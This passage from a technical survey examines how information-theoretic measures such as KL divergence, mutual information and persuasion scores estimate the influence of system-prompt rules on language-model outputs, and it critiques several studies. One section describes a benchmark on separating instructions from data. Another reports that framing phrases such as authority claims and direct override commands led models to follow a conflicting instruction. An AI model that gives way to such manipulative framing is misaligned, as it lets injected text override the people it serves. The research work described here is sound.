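The alternative is to sample replies under each prompt, sort them into categories and put the observed frequencies into the formulas for KL divergence or mutual information. Suppose the shop's assistant answers the French message 50 times with the English rule and 50 times without it. If 45 replies are in English with the rule and 25 without, the estimated KL divergence is 0.368 nats and the estimated mutual information is 0.102 nats.

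As with truncated sampling, the KL estimate is infinite if a category has no replies in the reference condition. A common fix is to add a small constant to every count, but the result depends heavily on the constant. If 25 of 50 replies are in Finnish with a rule and none are in Finnish without it, adding 0.5 gives an estimate of 1.62 nats, and adding 0.05 gives 2.76. Mutual information between prompt and category stays finite, so it is usually the safer choice for counts.

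### The upward bias of small samples

Both estimates tend to be too high. Two samples from the same distribution rarely have exactly the same frequencies, and the formulas treat any difference as influence. For $K$ prompts, $C$ categories and $N$ replies in total, a prompt with no effect has an average estimated mutual information of about

$$\frac{(K-1)(C-1)}{2N}$$

| Prompts | Categories | Replies in total | Average estimate when the true value is zero (nats) |
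|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0045 |
| 8 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0315 |

A rule that really raised compliance from 35% to 65% would give a value of 0.045 nats, so an estimate of that size is not negligible. The KL divergence estimated from the same 100 replies is too high by about 0.18 nats, provided no category is empty. Testing more queries with only 100 replies each doesn't remove the bias, because every query's estimate has the same upward bias, and averaging preserves it.

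A permutation check shows whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce. The researcher shuffles the prompt labels among the replies, recomputes the mutual information and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the replies come from several queries, the researcher has to shuffle the labels separately within each query. With two prompts, ten categories and 100 replies in total, about one shuffled estimate in twenty exceeds 0.085 nats, so an estimate above that from the unshuffled data is reasonable evidence of an effect.

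The simplest correction, named after Miller and Madow, evaluates the formula counting only the categories that occur in the samples, then subtracts the result from the estimate. A corrected estimate can be slightly negative. The researcher should leave negative values unchanged when averaging over queries, because rounding them up to zero would bring back part of the bias.

The correction fails when most categories contain only one or two replies. The extreme case is treating every distinct text as its own category. A hundred long replies will probably all differ, and the estimated mutual information between prompt and reply is then 0.693 nats, the maximum for two prompts, even if the prompts have no effect. The permutation check reveals this error because shuffled labels also give 0.693 nats.

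### Guessing which prompt produced a reply

Contrastive estimation avoids fixed categories. A judge, which may be a trained classifier or another language model, sees a reply and $K$ candidate prompts, one of which produced it. The judge gives each candidate a probability. If $q$ is the probability it gives to the correct one, then on average

$$I \ge \ln K + \mathbb{E}[\ln q]$$

An ideal judge would give each prompt a probability proportional to how likely that prompt was to produce the reply. The right-hand side would then equal the average log-ratio computed from token probabilities in the previous section. Any other judge gives a lower value on average, as long as it is tested on replies it wasn't trained on.

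Estimates are particularly poor when the judge is overconfident. For the English rule with two equally likely prompts, a judge that looks only at the language of the reply can pick the right prompt 70% of the time. If it also states suitable probabilities, the estimate equals the true value of 0.102 nats. If it makes the same guesses but claims 99% confidence every time, the estimate is −0.695 nats.

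Since $q$ can't exceed 1, this estimate has the same ceiling of $\ln K$ as the one from token probabilities. The ceiling matters when the candidates come from a larger pool. If each of 1,000 prompts has its own unmistakable reply, the true mutual information is 6.91 nats, but the estimate from a perfect judge with eight candidates would be only 2.08. Training methods that raise a contrastive bound have the same ceiling.

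More candidates raise the ceiling, but samples limit what any method can establish. Suppose a researcher draws 100 prompts from a pool of 10,000 and samples one reply to each. There is a 61% chance that no prompt comes up twice. If all the replies also differ, the data are equally consistent with a model that gives every prompt its own fixed reply, which has mutual information of 9.21 nats, and a model that ignores the prompt and never repeats itself, which has mutual information of zero. Telling the two apart requires an assumption about what the replies mean. In general, a lower bound that holds with high confidence for every possible distribution can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. This limit hardly matters for a single rule that is present or absent, because the mutual information can't exceed 0.693 nats.

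### Asking a language model for the probabilities

Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, tested whether a language model can estimate pointwise mutual information when asked directly for probabilities. Their benchmark uses human answers with known frequencies. For example, when people see the word "shove" and name the first word that comes to mind, 94% say "push". Across all cue words, "push" makes up only 0.05% of answers, so the pointwise mutual information is 7.54 nats.

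Their method lists the answer in question among a few alternatives and asks the model to divide 100% between them. With a closed list the probabilities come out too high, because the model has to ignore every answer that isn't listed. PromptNCE therefore adds the option "other". A separate request, with a few examples from the dataset, asks how common the answer is overall. The table gives rank correlations with the human data for Claude Sonnet 4, on 500 pairs per dataset:

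| Dataset | Possible answers | Probability given the input, closed list | The same, with "other" | Pointwise mutual information, PromptNCE | Pointwise mutual information, ranking by true overall frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | 10,469 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 28 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Logical relation of two sentences | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.03 |

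The "other" option helps most when the list covers few of the possible answers. But the last column shows that, in the first two datasets, one could rank the pairs better by using only the true frequency of each answer and ignoring the input. When Woodrow and Piech gave PromptNCE those true frequencies, its correlation on the emotions data rose only to 0.65, still below the 0.77 from the frequencies alone. The model's estimates of how the input changes the answer therefore made that ranking worse.

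Asking the model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. In ten runs of a simpler version on 50 word pairs, the model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 with each other but only about 0.43 with the human data. A rank correlation also ignores scale, so even a high one wouldn't show that the values in nats are right. Moreover, the benchmark tests a model's estimates of people's answers, while a researcher studying system prompts would need estimates of how a rule changes a model's replies.

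### How the categories decide what is measured

Counting replies by category measures a rule's influence only on the categories the researcher chose. If these are "obeys" and "violates", the compliance rates with and without the rule determine both the KL divergence and the mutual information. A behavioural test on the same replies already gives those rates and shows whether compliance rose or fell. Estimates computed from the rates can't predict later violations better than the test data they came from.

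Other categories can reveal changes that a compliance test misses. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, sorted programs by the algorithm they used, in 46,535 runs on 11 programming tasks. The prompts contained cues such as a request for readable code, a job title or a team name. One task was to list the contents of a tree-shaped data structure. The programs passed every test under both cues in the table, so a check of correctness would have found no difference:

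| Cue | Recursion | Explicit stack | Morris traversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0% |
| Low memory use | 0% | 34.3% | 65.7% |

With 35 runs per cue, these frequencies give a mutual information of 0.565 nats, or 0.55 after the correction, out of a maximum of 0.693. Narula and colleagues pooled runs from 15 model configurations, so the figure describes a mixture of models.

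The evidence is weaker for cues that should not matter, such as colours and project names. The study measured the effect of cues as the gap between an algorithm's highest and lowest rates across them, and this gap averaged 26.1 percentage points for neutral cues. But each rate came from only five runs per model. A model that picked one algorithm 90% of the time, whatever the cue, would show an average gap of 32 points across nine cues by chance. The median gap was zero, so in many cases neutral cues had no visible effect. A task on computing Fibonacci numbers provides better evidence. Pooled over models, 35% of programs used a memory-saving method when the prompt had no cue, compared with 68% to 84% when it contained a meaningless identifier.

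One reply per prompt isn't enough, even at temperature zero, where users often expect identical output. Narula and colleagues ran 5,674 combinations of model, task and cue at that setting, typically five times each, and 16.5% of the combinations produced more than one algorithm.

A smaller test compared the categories with token probabilities. GPT-4o used the same algorithm in all 15 programs, so the counts showed no influence from the prompt. When the prompt described the model as a computer science professor, words linked to a different algorithm reached peak probabilities of 76% to 99.9%. When it described a junior developer, they reached at most 1.2%. A token with a probability of 99.9% is almost certain to appear in the reply, so the professor prompt probably changed what the model wrote about algorithms without changing which algorithm it used.

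### From a divergence to an observable score

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, began with a KL divergence and replaced it with counts. They wanted to measure whether a model treats a sentence differently when it appears among the instructions than when it appears in the text to be processed. Write $s$ for the task instructions, $d$ for the data, $x$ for an unrelated request (the probe) and $g$ for the output distribution. The separation score is

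$$\mathrm{sep} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(g(s+x,\,d)\,\|\,g(s,\,x+d)\big)$$

In the experiments, the system prompt held the instructions and the user message held the data. The score therefore measures the influence of a sentence in the system prompt compared with the same sentence in the user message.

Estimating this measure directly requires probabilities that many services withhold, so Zverev and colleagues chose probes with one-word answers. In one case, the task is to classify the sentiment of a business report, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the reply, the model has answered the probe. Among cases where the answer word appears when the probe is in the system prompt, the observable score is the share where the word doesn't appear when the probe is in the user message.

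Across 9,160 cases, GPT-4 scored 20.8%, and the other eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. Wording that told GPT-4 which part to execute raised its score to 95.3%. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 81.8%, but the share of system-prompt probes they answered fell from 67.8% to 19.2%.

A high observable score implies a large divergence only if the model also answers most of the probes in the system prompt. With the better wording, GPT-4 gave the answer word in 96.6% of replies when the probe was in the system prompt, and the reported figures imply at most 7.9% when it was in the user message, so the average divergence must be at least 2.3 nats. But a model that gave the answer word 6% of the time for every probe, whether the probe was in the system prompt or the user message, would score about 94% even though the divergence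 could be zero. The fine-tuned Gemma-2B scored 87.2% while giving the answer word in only 6.2% of replies with the probe in the system prompt, so its score is weak evidence of separation. A low score also proves little, because the replies may differ in ways other than the answer word. The paper's claim that a low score implies many words that distinguish the two conditions is backwards, since each such word raises the score. *ASIDE* (2025), a later paper on building the separation into a model's architecture, nevertheless uses the observable score itself as its main measure.

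### Framing phrases and nonsense text

In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used categories that show which of two instructions a change favors. They gave five open-weight models two conflicting instructions, such as to argue that remote work raises productivity and to argue that it lowers it, and put a short phrase like "As your system administrator" before the second. Another model sorted each reply by whether it followed the first instruction, the second, both or neither. They tested 400 phrases and 50 pairs of instructions, all in user messages with no system prompt.

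The experiment by Geng and colleagues had two reference conditions, one with no added phrase and one with nonsense text before the second instruction. With no phrase, Qwen3-Next-80B tried to follow both instructions 97% of the time, so it followed only the second at most 3% of the time. With nonsense text, the Qwen models followed only the second instruction 42.1% of the time. A researcher who compared a rule with an empty prompt could therefore attribute an effect to the rule's meaning when almost any inserted text would have the same effect.

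Meaningful phrases still increased the rate of following the second instruction by 43% to 233% relative to nonsense text, depending on the model. Appeals to reciprocity, claims of authority and direct commands to override worked best, and the 13 kinds of phrase ranked similarly across models. The ten most effective individual phrases reached rates of 74% to 85%, while the ten least effective stayed below 11%.

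### Removing one piece of information

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, judged influence one answer at a time. They gave a model a question together with information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. If the model gave that answer, they removed the information and sampled four new answers. They called the information influential if at most one of the four matched the suggested answer and non-influential if at least three did, and they excluded cases with exactly two matches.

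The method needs few samples, but its labels are noisy when the model's answers vary between samples. If a model gives the suggested answer half the time with or without the suggestion, the method labels the suggestion influential in about 16% of cases. It also labels information non-influential if it makes the suggested answer less likely.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a model's own account could replace this resampling. They asked eleven frontier models to name any information that their answer depended on. Nine named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55% of cases, but it also named 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Training on labels from resampling improved four smaller models' reports about user suggestions, but barely helped with notes in the system prompt. For these notes, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy, averaged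 over influential and non-influential cases, from 0.62 to 0.63, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

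## Experiments that vary the context and measure the shift

Zhou and colleagues removed one piece of information at a time and counted how many answers changed. Du and colleagues put hundreds of different sentences before the same question and used the model's probabilities to measure how much each sentence shifted the answer. They also tested whether these measurements agree with the answers the model gives, which matters to anyone applying such scores to system-prompt rules.

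### Persuasion score and susceptibility

For a context $c$, a query $q$ and possible answers $a$, the persuasion score is

$$\psi(c,q)=\sum_a p(a\mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid c,q)}{p(a\mid q)}$$

This is the KL divergence of the answer distribution with the context from $p(a\mid q)$, the average distribution over all contexts. Susceptibility is the average persuasion score for a query:

$$\chi(q)=\sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q)=H(A\mid q)-H(A\mid C,q)$$

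Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as "capital" and "highest point", from YAGO, a database of facts. For each relation they sampled 50 real entities and used GPT-4 to invent 50 more. They wrote six contexts about each entity, or 600 per relation: two plain statements ("The capital of Slovenia is Oz"), two assertive ones that added "definitely", and two negated ones. They placed these contexts before two open and two yes–no questions about each entity, and ran six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the resulting prompts.

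For any one question, only six of the 600 contexts mention the entity it asks about, so the reference distribution is almost entirely the average answer after an irrelevant sentence. This helps because any effect that all the sentences share, such as making another statement about capitals more likely, drops out of the score. But susceptibility may mostly measure how far irrelevant sentences move the answer. If the six relevant contexts scored 3 nats each and the other 594 scored 0.1 nats each, susceptibility would be 0.129 nats, and about three quarters of it would come from the irrelevant contexts.

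### What made contexts persuasive

The table shows the percentage of the 122 relations with a statistically significant difference:

| Comparison | Models | Open questions | Yes–no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant contexts more persuasive than irrelevant ones | All six (range) | 95–100% | 83–100% |
| Negated contexts differ from plain ones, in either direction | Pythia 6.9B | 74% | 88% |
| Invented entities more susceptible than real ones | Pythia 6.9B | 60% | 50% |

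The score passes the basic check of relevance. Negation often changed the score, raising it for some relations and lowering it for others. Assertive contexts were more persuasive than plain ones for most yes–no questions but for few open ones, and the effect was largest in the 1.4-billion and 2.8-billion-parameter models. Du and colleagues suspect that words such as "definitely" and "not" push the model towards "Yes" and "No" by simple association. Adding emphasis to a rule might raise its persuasion score in the same way without making the model more likely to follow it.

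Context had less influence on answers about familiar entities. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, susceptibility on open questions fell as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the rank correlation was only −0.23, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The trend was not significant for yes–no questions. The gap in susceptibility between real and invented entities generally grew with model size and was not significant in the smallest model. This fits the explanation that larger models have stronger prior knowledge of real entities.

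### Whether the scores track changed answers

To validate the persuasion score, Du and colleagues generated answers with the 6.9-billion-parameter model and sorted them by whether they matched the context, the original answer or neither. For 59% of open query topics but only 34% of yes–no topics, contexts that the model's answer matched had significantly higher persuasion scores than contexts that left the original answer unchanged.

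The number of possible answers helps explain the gap. In an open question, the answer "Oz" might have a probability of 0.1% on average over contexts. A context that raises it to 60% has a score of at least 3.47 nats, so success almost guarantees a high score. In a yes–no question, a small push can change the answer and a large push can leave it alone. Suppose that "Yes" has an average probability of 55%:

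| Probability of "Yes" with the context | Most likely answer | Persuasion score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Changes to "No" | 0.020 |
| 99% | Stays "Yes" | 0.544 |

The context that leaves the answer unchanged scores 27 times as high as the one that changes it. This may have happened often in the experiment, because the original answer to every yes–no question was "Yes", and Du and colleagues suggest that the contexts may have made the model more confident in that word. A model often has a similar two-way choice with a rule in a system prompt, to obey or violate it, so the rule's score could be misleading in the same way.

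The percentages give the share of topics with a significant difference, so they don't measure the score's accuracy on individual contexts. Some topics may also have missed significance because the scores used only the first token of the answer.

The validation compared susceptibility with the memorization ratio. Among contexts that contradict the model's original answer, this ratio is the number of times the model kept that answer, divided by the number of times it gave either the original answer or the context's. The highest susceptibility scores fell as the memorization ratio rose, but scores below that ceiling varied widely. This is weaker evidence for the measure than a straightforward inverse relationship would have been.

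A two-answer example shows why there is only a ceiling. Suppose half the contexts give "Yes" a probability of 52% and the other half give it 48%. The most likely answer changes half the time, but susceptibility is only 0.0008 nats. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the answer also changes half the time, but susceptibility is 0.637 nats. Frequent changes are compatible with almost any score. But if the most likely answer never changes, its probability is always at least 50%, and susceptibility can't exceed ln 1.25, or 0.223 nats.

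Below the ceiling, typical susceptibility for open questions mostly fell as the memorization ratio rose, as expected. For yes–no questions, susceptibility rose with the ratio, which is again what would happen if contexts made the model more confident in a "Yes" it was already giving.

The scores varied little when Du and colleagues drew a different sample of contexts or reworded a yes–no question. They differed more between the question "What is the capital of Slovenia?" and the unfinished sentence "The capital of Slovenia is", probably because the second has many more plausible continuations. A rule's score could also depend on how the user phrases a request.

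Du and colleagues did not test any system-prompt rule. Their contexts were statements, mostly about facts, and the Pythia models they tested are old base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They do define a version of the persuasion score that averages over entities, and suggest it for contexts such as "Only give wrong answers to questions", which is close to a rule. Liu and colleagues later computed susceptibility for instruction-tuned LLaMA models, but they too used factual queries.

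### Comparing a rule with a neutral edit

The nonsense text that Geng and colleagues inserted showed that an edit can shift a model's output whatever it means. Yang and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. They swapped the gender in each question and, separately, paraphrased one sentence so that about the same share of tokens changed. They tested two models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1:

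| Model | Measure | Gender swapped | Paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Changed answers | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 points |
| 8 billion parameters | Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.101 | 0.096 | 0.005 |
| 70 billion parameters | Changed answers | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 points |
| 70 billion parameters | Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.009 |

After subtracting the effect of the paraphrase, about 5% of the apparent effect remains in the smaller model and about 20% in the larger one. Only the larger model's remainder is statistically significant, at the 5% level.

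The neutral edit has to be about as large as the edit under study. In a separate test on patient descriptions, a paraphrase that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of the answers about whether a patient could manage at home, while one that changed 60% of the tokens altered 14%. Comparing a long rule with a short neutral edit would therefore make the rule look more influential than it is.

Yang and colleagues then repeated part of an earlier study, MedPerturb, which reported that gender and writing style affect models' medical decisions. They used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-no questions and two Llama 3.1 models. They edited the descriptions by swapping or removing the patient's gender, adding hedges such as "maybe", or adding expressive language such as exclamations. Of 120 tests comparing these edits with the paraphrase, five were significant, all for expressive language in the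 8-billion-parameter model.

The measured effect depended considerably on the choice of neutral edit. On the question about managing at home, expressive language changed the 8-billion-parameter model's answers 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did, and 26 points more often than an unrelated sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment". For the 70-billion-parameter model, the differences were 2 and 10 points. Running the unedited prompt repeatedly was too weak a control. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant when compared with the paraphrase.

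The experiment could easily have missed a small effect of gender, so these results don't rule one out. It used 100 descriptions and a strict correction for multiple tests, and any paraphrase that accidentally changed the meaning would have made a gender effect harder to detect. But the method does detect strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's.

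For a system-prompt rule, a suitable neutral edit would be an unrelated sentence of similar length. To test "reply only in English", the shop could replace it with a sentence about when the company was founded. A researcher could measure each version's divergence from a prompt with neither sentence and test whether the rule's divergence is larger across many queries. The difference between the two divergences compares their sizes but doesn't measure the divergence caused by the rule's meaning, since the two shifts can go in different directions. The researcher could also compute a single divergence of the prompt with the rule from the prompt with the neutral sentence. They would still need to check for sampling noise and for any effect of the particular neutral sentence.

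### Which measures detect a shift

Yang and colleagues also added random noise of known size to the models' actual outputs and counted how often each measure detected it. KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence detected moderate effects at a high rate. The detection rates for mutual information, the rate of changed answers and the phi coefficient (the correlation between two yes-or-no variables) stayed near the 5% false-alarm rate. When 99 of 100 answers were "yes", as is usual for a rule that a model nearly always obeys, mutual information and phi never detected the noise.

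The weaker measures lose information because they first turn each probability into a single answer. Regression on the model's scores avoids this and also gives the direction of the effect. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, asked for each person's profession, and swapped the person's gender. They measured these effects relative to a paraphrase:

| Measure | Effect of swapping gender |
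|---|---|
| Changed answers | +0.7 percentage points |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | +0.005 |
| KL divergence | +0.022 |
| Regression coefficient (log-odds of "professor") | −0.485 for a swap to female |

All four effects were statistically significant, but the first three don't show which profession gained probability. According to the regression, changing a biography to female reduced the odds of "professor" by about 38%. This reduction rarely changed the model's answer because the model was usually very confident. In the smaller Qwen3-8B, tested on 1,724 biographies, the two divergences were still significant, but mutual information and the rate of changed answers were not.

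The same regression would suit a rule with a clear yes-or-no outcome. The coefficient is about +2.2 for the English rule and −2.2 for the version that backfires.

Yang and colleagues compute mutual information between paired answers, so a high value normally means stability, whereas high susceptibility means that the context matters. But mutual information can also be high when an edit reverses every answer. If half of 100 answers are "yes", it is 0.693 nats whether the edit reverses all of them or none, because each original answer determines the new one in both cases. The phi coefficient distinguishes the two cases, since it is −1 if every answer is reversed and +1 if none is. Mutual information can also be low when no answer changes. If 99 of 100 original answers are "yes", it can't exceed 0.056 nats.

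### How added phrases shift many models

A system prompt usually contains several rules, so it would help to know whether their effects add up. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* provides some evidence from 552 models. Each model scored the same 10,000 responses from a dataset of prompt-response pairs. A model's log-probabilities for these responses give its position on a map, and editing the prompts shifts that position. One edit added "Let's think step by step" to every prompt, another repeated the prompt, and a third did both.

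In a two-dimensional plot, the models moved in broadly similar directions after each edit. The plot probably exaggerates the similarity, because its axes come from the average shifts and leave out movement in any other direction.

The shift from both edits together was close to the sum of the two separate shifts, with a median error of 6.2%. However, the denominator of that percentage includes both the length of the shift and the model's distance from the average model, which is unrelated to the edits. If that distance were ten times the length of the shift, a 6.2% error would be about 62% of the shift itself.

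Other results from the paper support additivity without depending on that denominator. Across models, the change in average log-probability from making both edits correlated at 0.987 with the sum of the changes from each edit alone. On five question-answering benchmarks, the corresponding correlations for changes in test scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. The sum therefore predicts which models change most, but the predicted and actual changes could still differ in size.

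If rules behaved this way, measuring them would be much cheaper. A researcher could estimate the effect of any combination of 20 rules from 21 prompts, one for each rule and one with none, instead of running over a million combinations. But the paper notes that additivity is what one would expect if each edit has a roughly linear effect, and rules that interact don't meet that condition. The three invented pairs of rules from the discussion of Shapley values illustrate this. The prediction adds each rule's shift in the log-odds of an English reply, starting from 50%:

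| Pair | English predicted by adding the shifts | English with both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 98.8% | 90% |
| Complementary | 50% | 90% |
| Opposed | 50% | 50% |

The effects add together only for the opposed pair. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and repeating the prompt are a fairly easy test because neither obviously duplicates or depends on the other. The paper acknowledges that it is unknown whether other prompt edits combine in the same way.

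The paper also compares two reference conditions, an empty prompt and a sample of unrelated prompts, by using each to estimate the mutual information between prompts and responses for 26 models. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.81, and the correlation between the resulting model rankings was 0.69. An empty prompt can therefore give a rough comparison of models, but some models' ranks depend on the reference.

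### Routing-style prefixes and output entropy

A study of prefixes tested wording closer to that of real system prompts. Zhang, Li and Li (2026), in *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)*, examined the idea that telling a model what kind of task it faces makes its internal activity more selective and its output more certain. They compared a prompt without a prefix with four alternatives:

- a correct tag, such as "[RouteTag=math]" before a mathematics problem
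- a wrong tag, such as the tag for code before the same problem
- a placebo tag containing a meaningless string
- an expert instruction, such as "You are a Math Expert"

Zhang and colleagues placed the prefixes before the user's prompt and left each model's default system prompt unchanged. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B on questions covering mathematics, output formatting and common sense. For each question and prefix, they generated five replies and averaged the entropy of the next-token distribution over each reply.

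Correct tags and expert instructions made the models' activations slightly less selective, contrary to the hypothesis. The placebo tag had almost no effect on this measure, so the shift was not simply a response to extra text. For output entropy, the paper reports only how its changes correlate with changes inside the model. It gives no average change for any prefix, so it doesn't show whether an expert instruction makes replies more or less certain.

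The correlations below are between the change in selectivity and the change in output entropy. A positive value means entropy tended to fall more on questions where the activations became less selective.

| Model | Expert instruction against no prefix | Correct tag against no prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.141 | 0.013 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.191 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.309 | 0.204 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the relationship as present in Qwen and near zero in the other two models. That fits the results for tags, but for expert instructions the models differ only in degree. Even the largest correlation explains less than 10% of the variation in entropy changes. Changes in attention to subject keywords predicted entropy changes no better, with correlations of 0.229 in Qwen, 0.117 in Llama and −0.072 in Mistral.

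The significance levels may also be overstated. The p-values for the attention correlations imply about 3,000 data points, but the appendix describes about 600 questions, so the analysis may have counted the five replies to each question as independent. The paper marks Mistral's correlation of 0.043 for tags as significant, but it would not be significant with 600 data points.

None of the reported entropy correlations uses the placebo tag as the reference, so part of the change in entropy could come from adding any prefix, regardless of its content. Entropy measures certainty rather than influence, so a study of system-prompt rules would also need to measure the divergence.

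## Experiments that raise mutual information and check the behaviour

Several experiments test whether raising an information measure changes a model's behaviour, which a correlation between the two can't show. Researchers choose prompts with a high value of the measure, train a model to increase it, or amplify a prompt's effect while the model writes, and then check what the model does. This is a harder test than correlation, because optimizing the measure may raise it in ways that have nothing to do with the intended behaviour. Training also changes a model in many ways at once, so an improvement is evidence for the measure only if they rule out other explanations, such as longer responses or better writing in general.

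### Choosing a prompt template without labels

A template is the fixed text around an input, such as a question that follows each film review and asks whether it is positive. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, wanted to find accurate templates without knowing the right answers. They chose the template with the highest mutual information between input and answer, which they estimated from $N$ inputs as

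$$\hat I_\theta = H\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N P_\theta(Y\mid x_i)\right)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H\left(P_\theta(Y\mid x_i)\right)$$

$P_\theta(Y\mid x_i)$ is the distribution over answers to input $x_i$ under template $\theta$. Sorensen and colleagues computed it by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that could begin each answer and rescaling the totals to sum to 1. The mutual information estimate is high when the answers vary from input to input and the model is confident about each one. They expected confident answers to be accurate because they believed GPT-3 was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives 60% probability are right about 60% of the time.

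The experiment used 20 templates for each of eight datasets and tested eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on 500 inputs per dataset. On the largest model, the template chosen by mutual information closed an average of 90% of the gap between the average template's accuracy and the best template's. For example, if the average accuracy were 60% and the best 80%, the chosen template would score 78%. It beat the average on all eight datasets and was the best of the 20 on three. With only a few labelled examples, choosing by mutual information also gave better templates than choosing by accuracy on those examples. With more labelled examples, choosing by accuracy often worked better.

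The method was unreliable on two datasets. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the best template for GPT-3 was right only 54% of the time, so the choice of template could make little difference. On COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, the smaller models were also close to chance. GPT-3 reached 78%, but the second-ranked template was much less accurate than the first. Sorensen and colleagues suggest combining the answers from the five highest-scoring templates to guard against such outliers.

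This measures how much the input changes the answer when the template is fixed. A system prompt's influence is how much changing the prompt changes the answer when the user's message is fixed, and the two measures can favour different prompts. Suppose half the shop's customers write in English and half in French, and the shop compares system prompts by the mutual information between the customer's language and the reply's. If the model always obeys its prompt, "reply only in English" scores zero because the customer's language makes no difference, and "reply in the customer's language" scores the maximum, 0.693 nats. The method would select the second prompt even if the shop needed English replies.

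Sorensen and colleagues also warn that high mutual information doesn't guarantee accuracy, because consistently wrong answers would score as highly as right ones. Their method probably worked because sensible templates rarely reverse a model's answers.

### Training a model to follow written principles

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, measured something closer to a system prompt's influence. Their method, SAMI, trains a model to increase the mutual information between its responses and a "constitution", a short list of principles in the prompt, for a given query. It uses no human ratings or model answers. In the first experiment it worked as follows:

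1. Claude 3 Opus writes principles about being helpful and harmless, together with their opposites. A constitution contains one version of each principle.
2. For each query, the software draws two constitutions and the model writes a response under each.
3. The software computes the probability of both responses under both constitutions, which gives a two-by-two table.
4. A training step makes each response more probable under its own constitution relative to the other entries in the same row and column.

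For $K$ constitutions $c_j$, each with a response $y_j$ to query $x$, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac1K\sum_k \pi(y_j\mid x,c_k)}+\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac1K\sum_k \pi(y_k\mid x,c_j)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability. The first term is the estimator for a pool of prompts from the section on token probabilities. If a response is four times as probable under its own constitution as under the other, that term is 0.470 nats, out of a maximum of 0.693 for two constitutions. The second term compares different responses under the same constitution.

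Fränken and colleagues call the objective a lower bound on mutual information, but the second term can exceed the true mutual information if the two constitutions in a pair are always opposites. If a model follows each constitution 90% of the time, the true value is 0.368 nats and the second term averages 0.460 nats.

In each of three rounds, the researchers trained the original model afresh on responses from the previous round's model. Training was very light; the last round for Mistral 7B consisted of six updates on 128 queries each. The estimated mutual information rose over the rounds, as expected, because training targets it. Before training, it was 1.27 for queries about helpfulness and 1.91 for queries about harmlessness. Both values exceed the maximum possible with two constitutions, so the evaluation must have compared more constitutions than each training step did.

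To check behaviour, GPT-4 compared pairs of responses and picked the one that better matched the principles. Each figure in the table is the share of 250 comparisons that the trained model won after three rounds:

| Task | Writer of the principles | Trained model | Against its own base model | Against Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, helpfulness | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral 7B | 66% | 54% |
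| Dialogue, harmlessness | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral 7B | 77% | 57% |
| Summaries | Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral 7B | 71% | 47% |
| Summaries | Mistral 7B Instruct | Mixtral 8x7B | 63% | 65% |
| Summaries | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral 7B | 70% | 44% |
| Summaries | Claude 3 Opus | Mixtral 8x7B | 62% | 68% |

The gains over the base models are clear, since the standard error is about three percentage points. The paper's claim that SAMI aligns models better than ordinary instruction tuning has much weaker support. The 54% for helpfulness is compatible with chance, and Mistral 7B lost to its instruction-tuned version on summaries. Mixtral won, but it is a larger model and was already slightly ahead before training.

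A third experiment trained Llama 3 70B on 15 summarization principles, such as writing like a pirate. The trained model beat its base model in 60% of comparisons on those principles and in 63% on five new ones. These win rates rose to 68% and 67% when the model could reason about the principles first. The results on the new principles suggest that the model learned something about following principles in general.

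All these figures are preferences between two responses, so they don't show how often either response broke a principle.

### Controls for length and general quality

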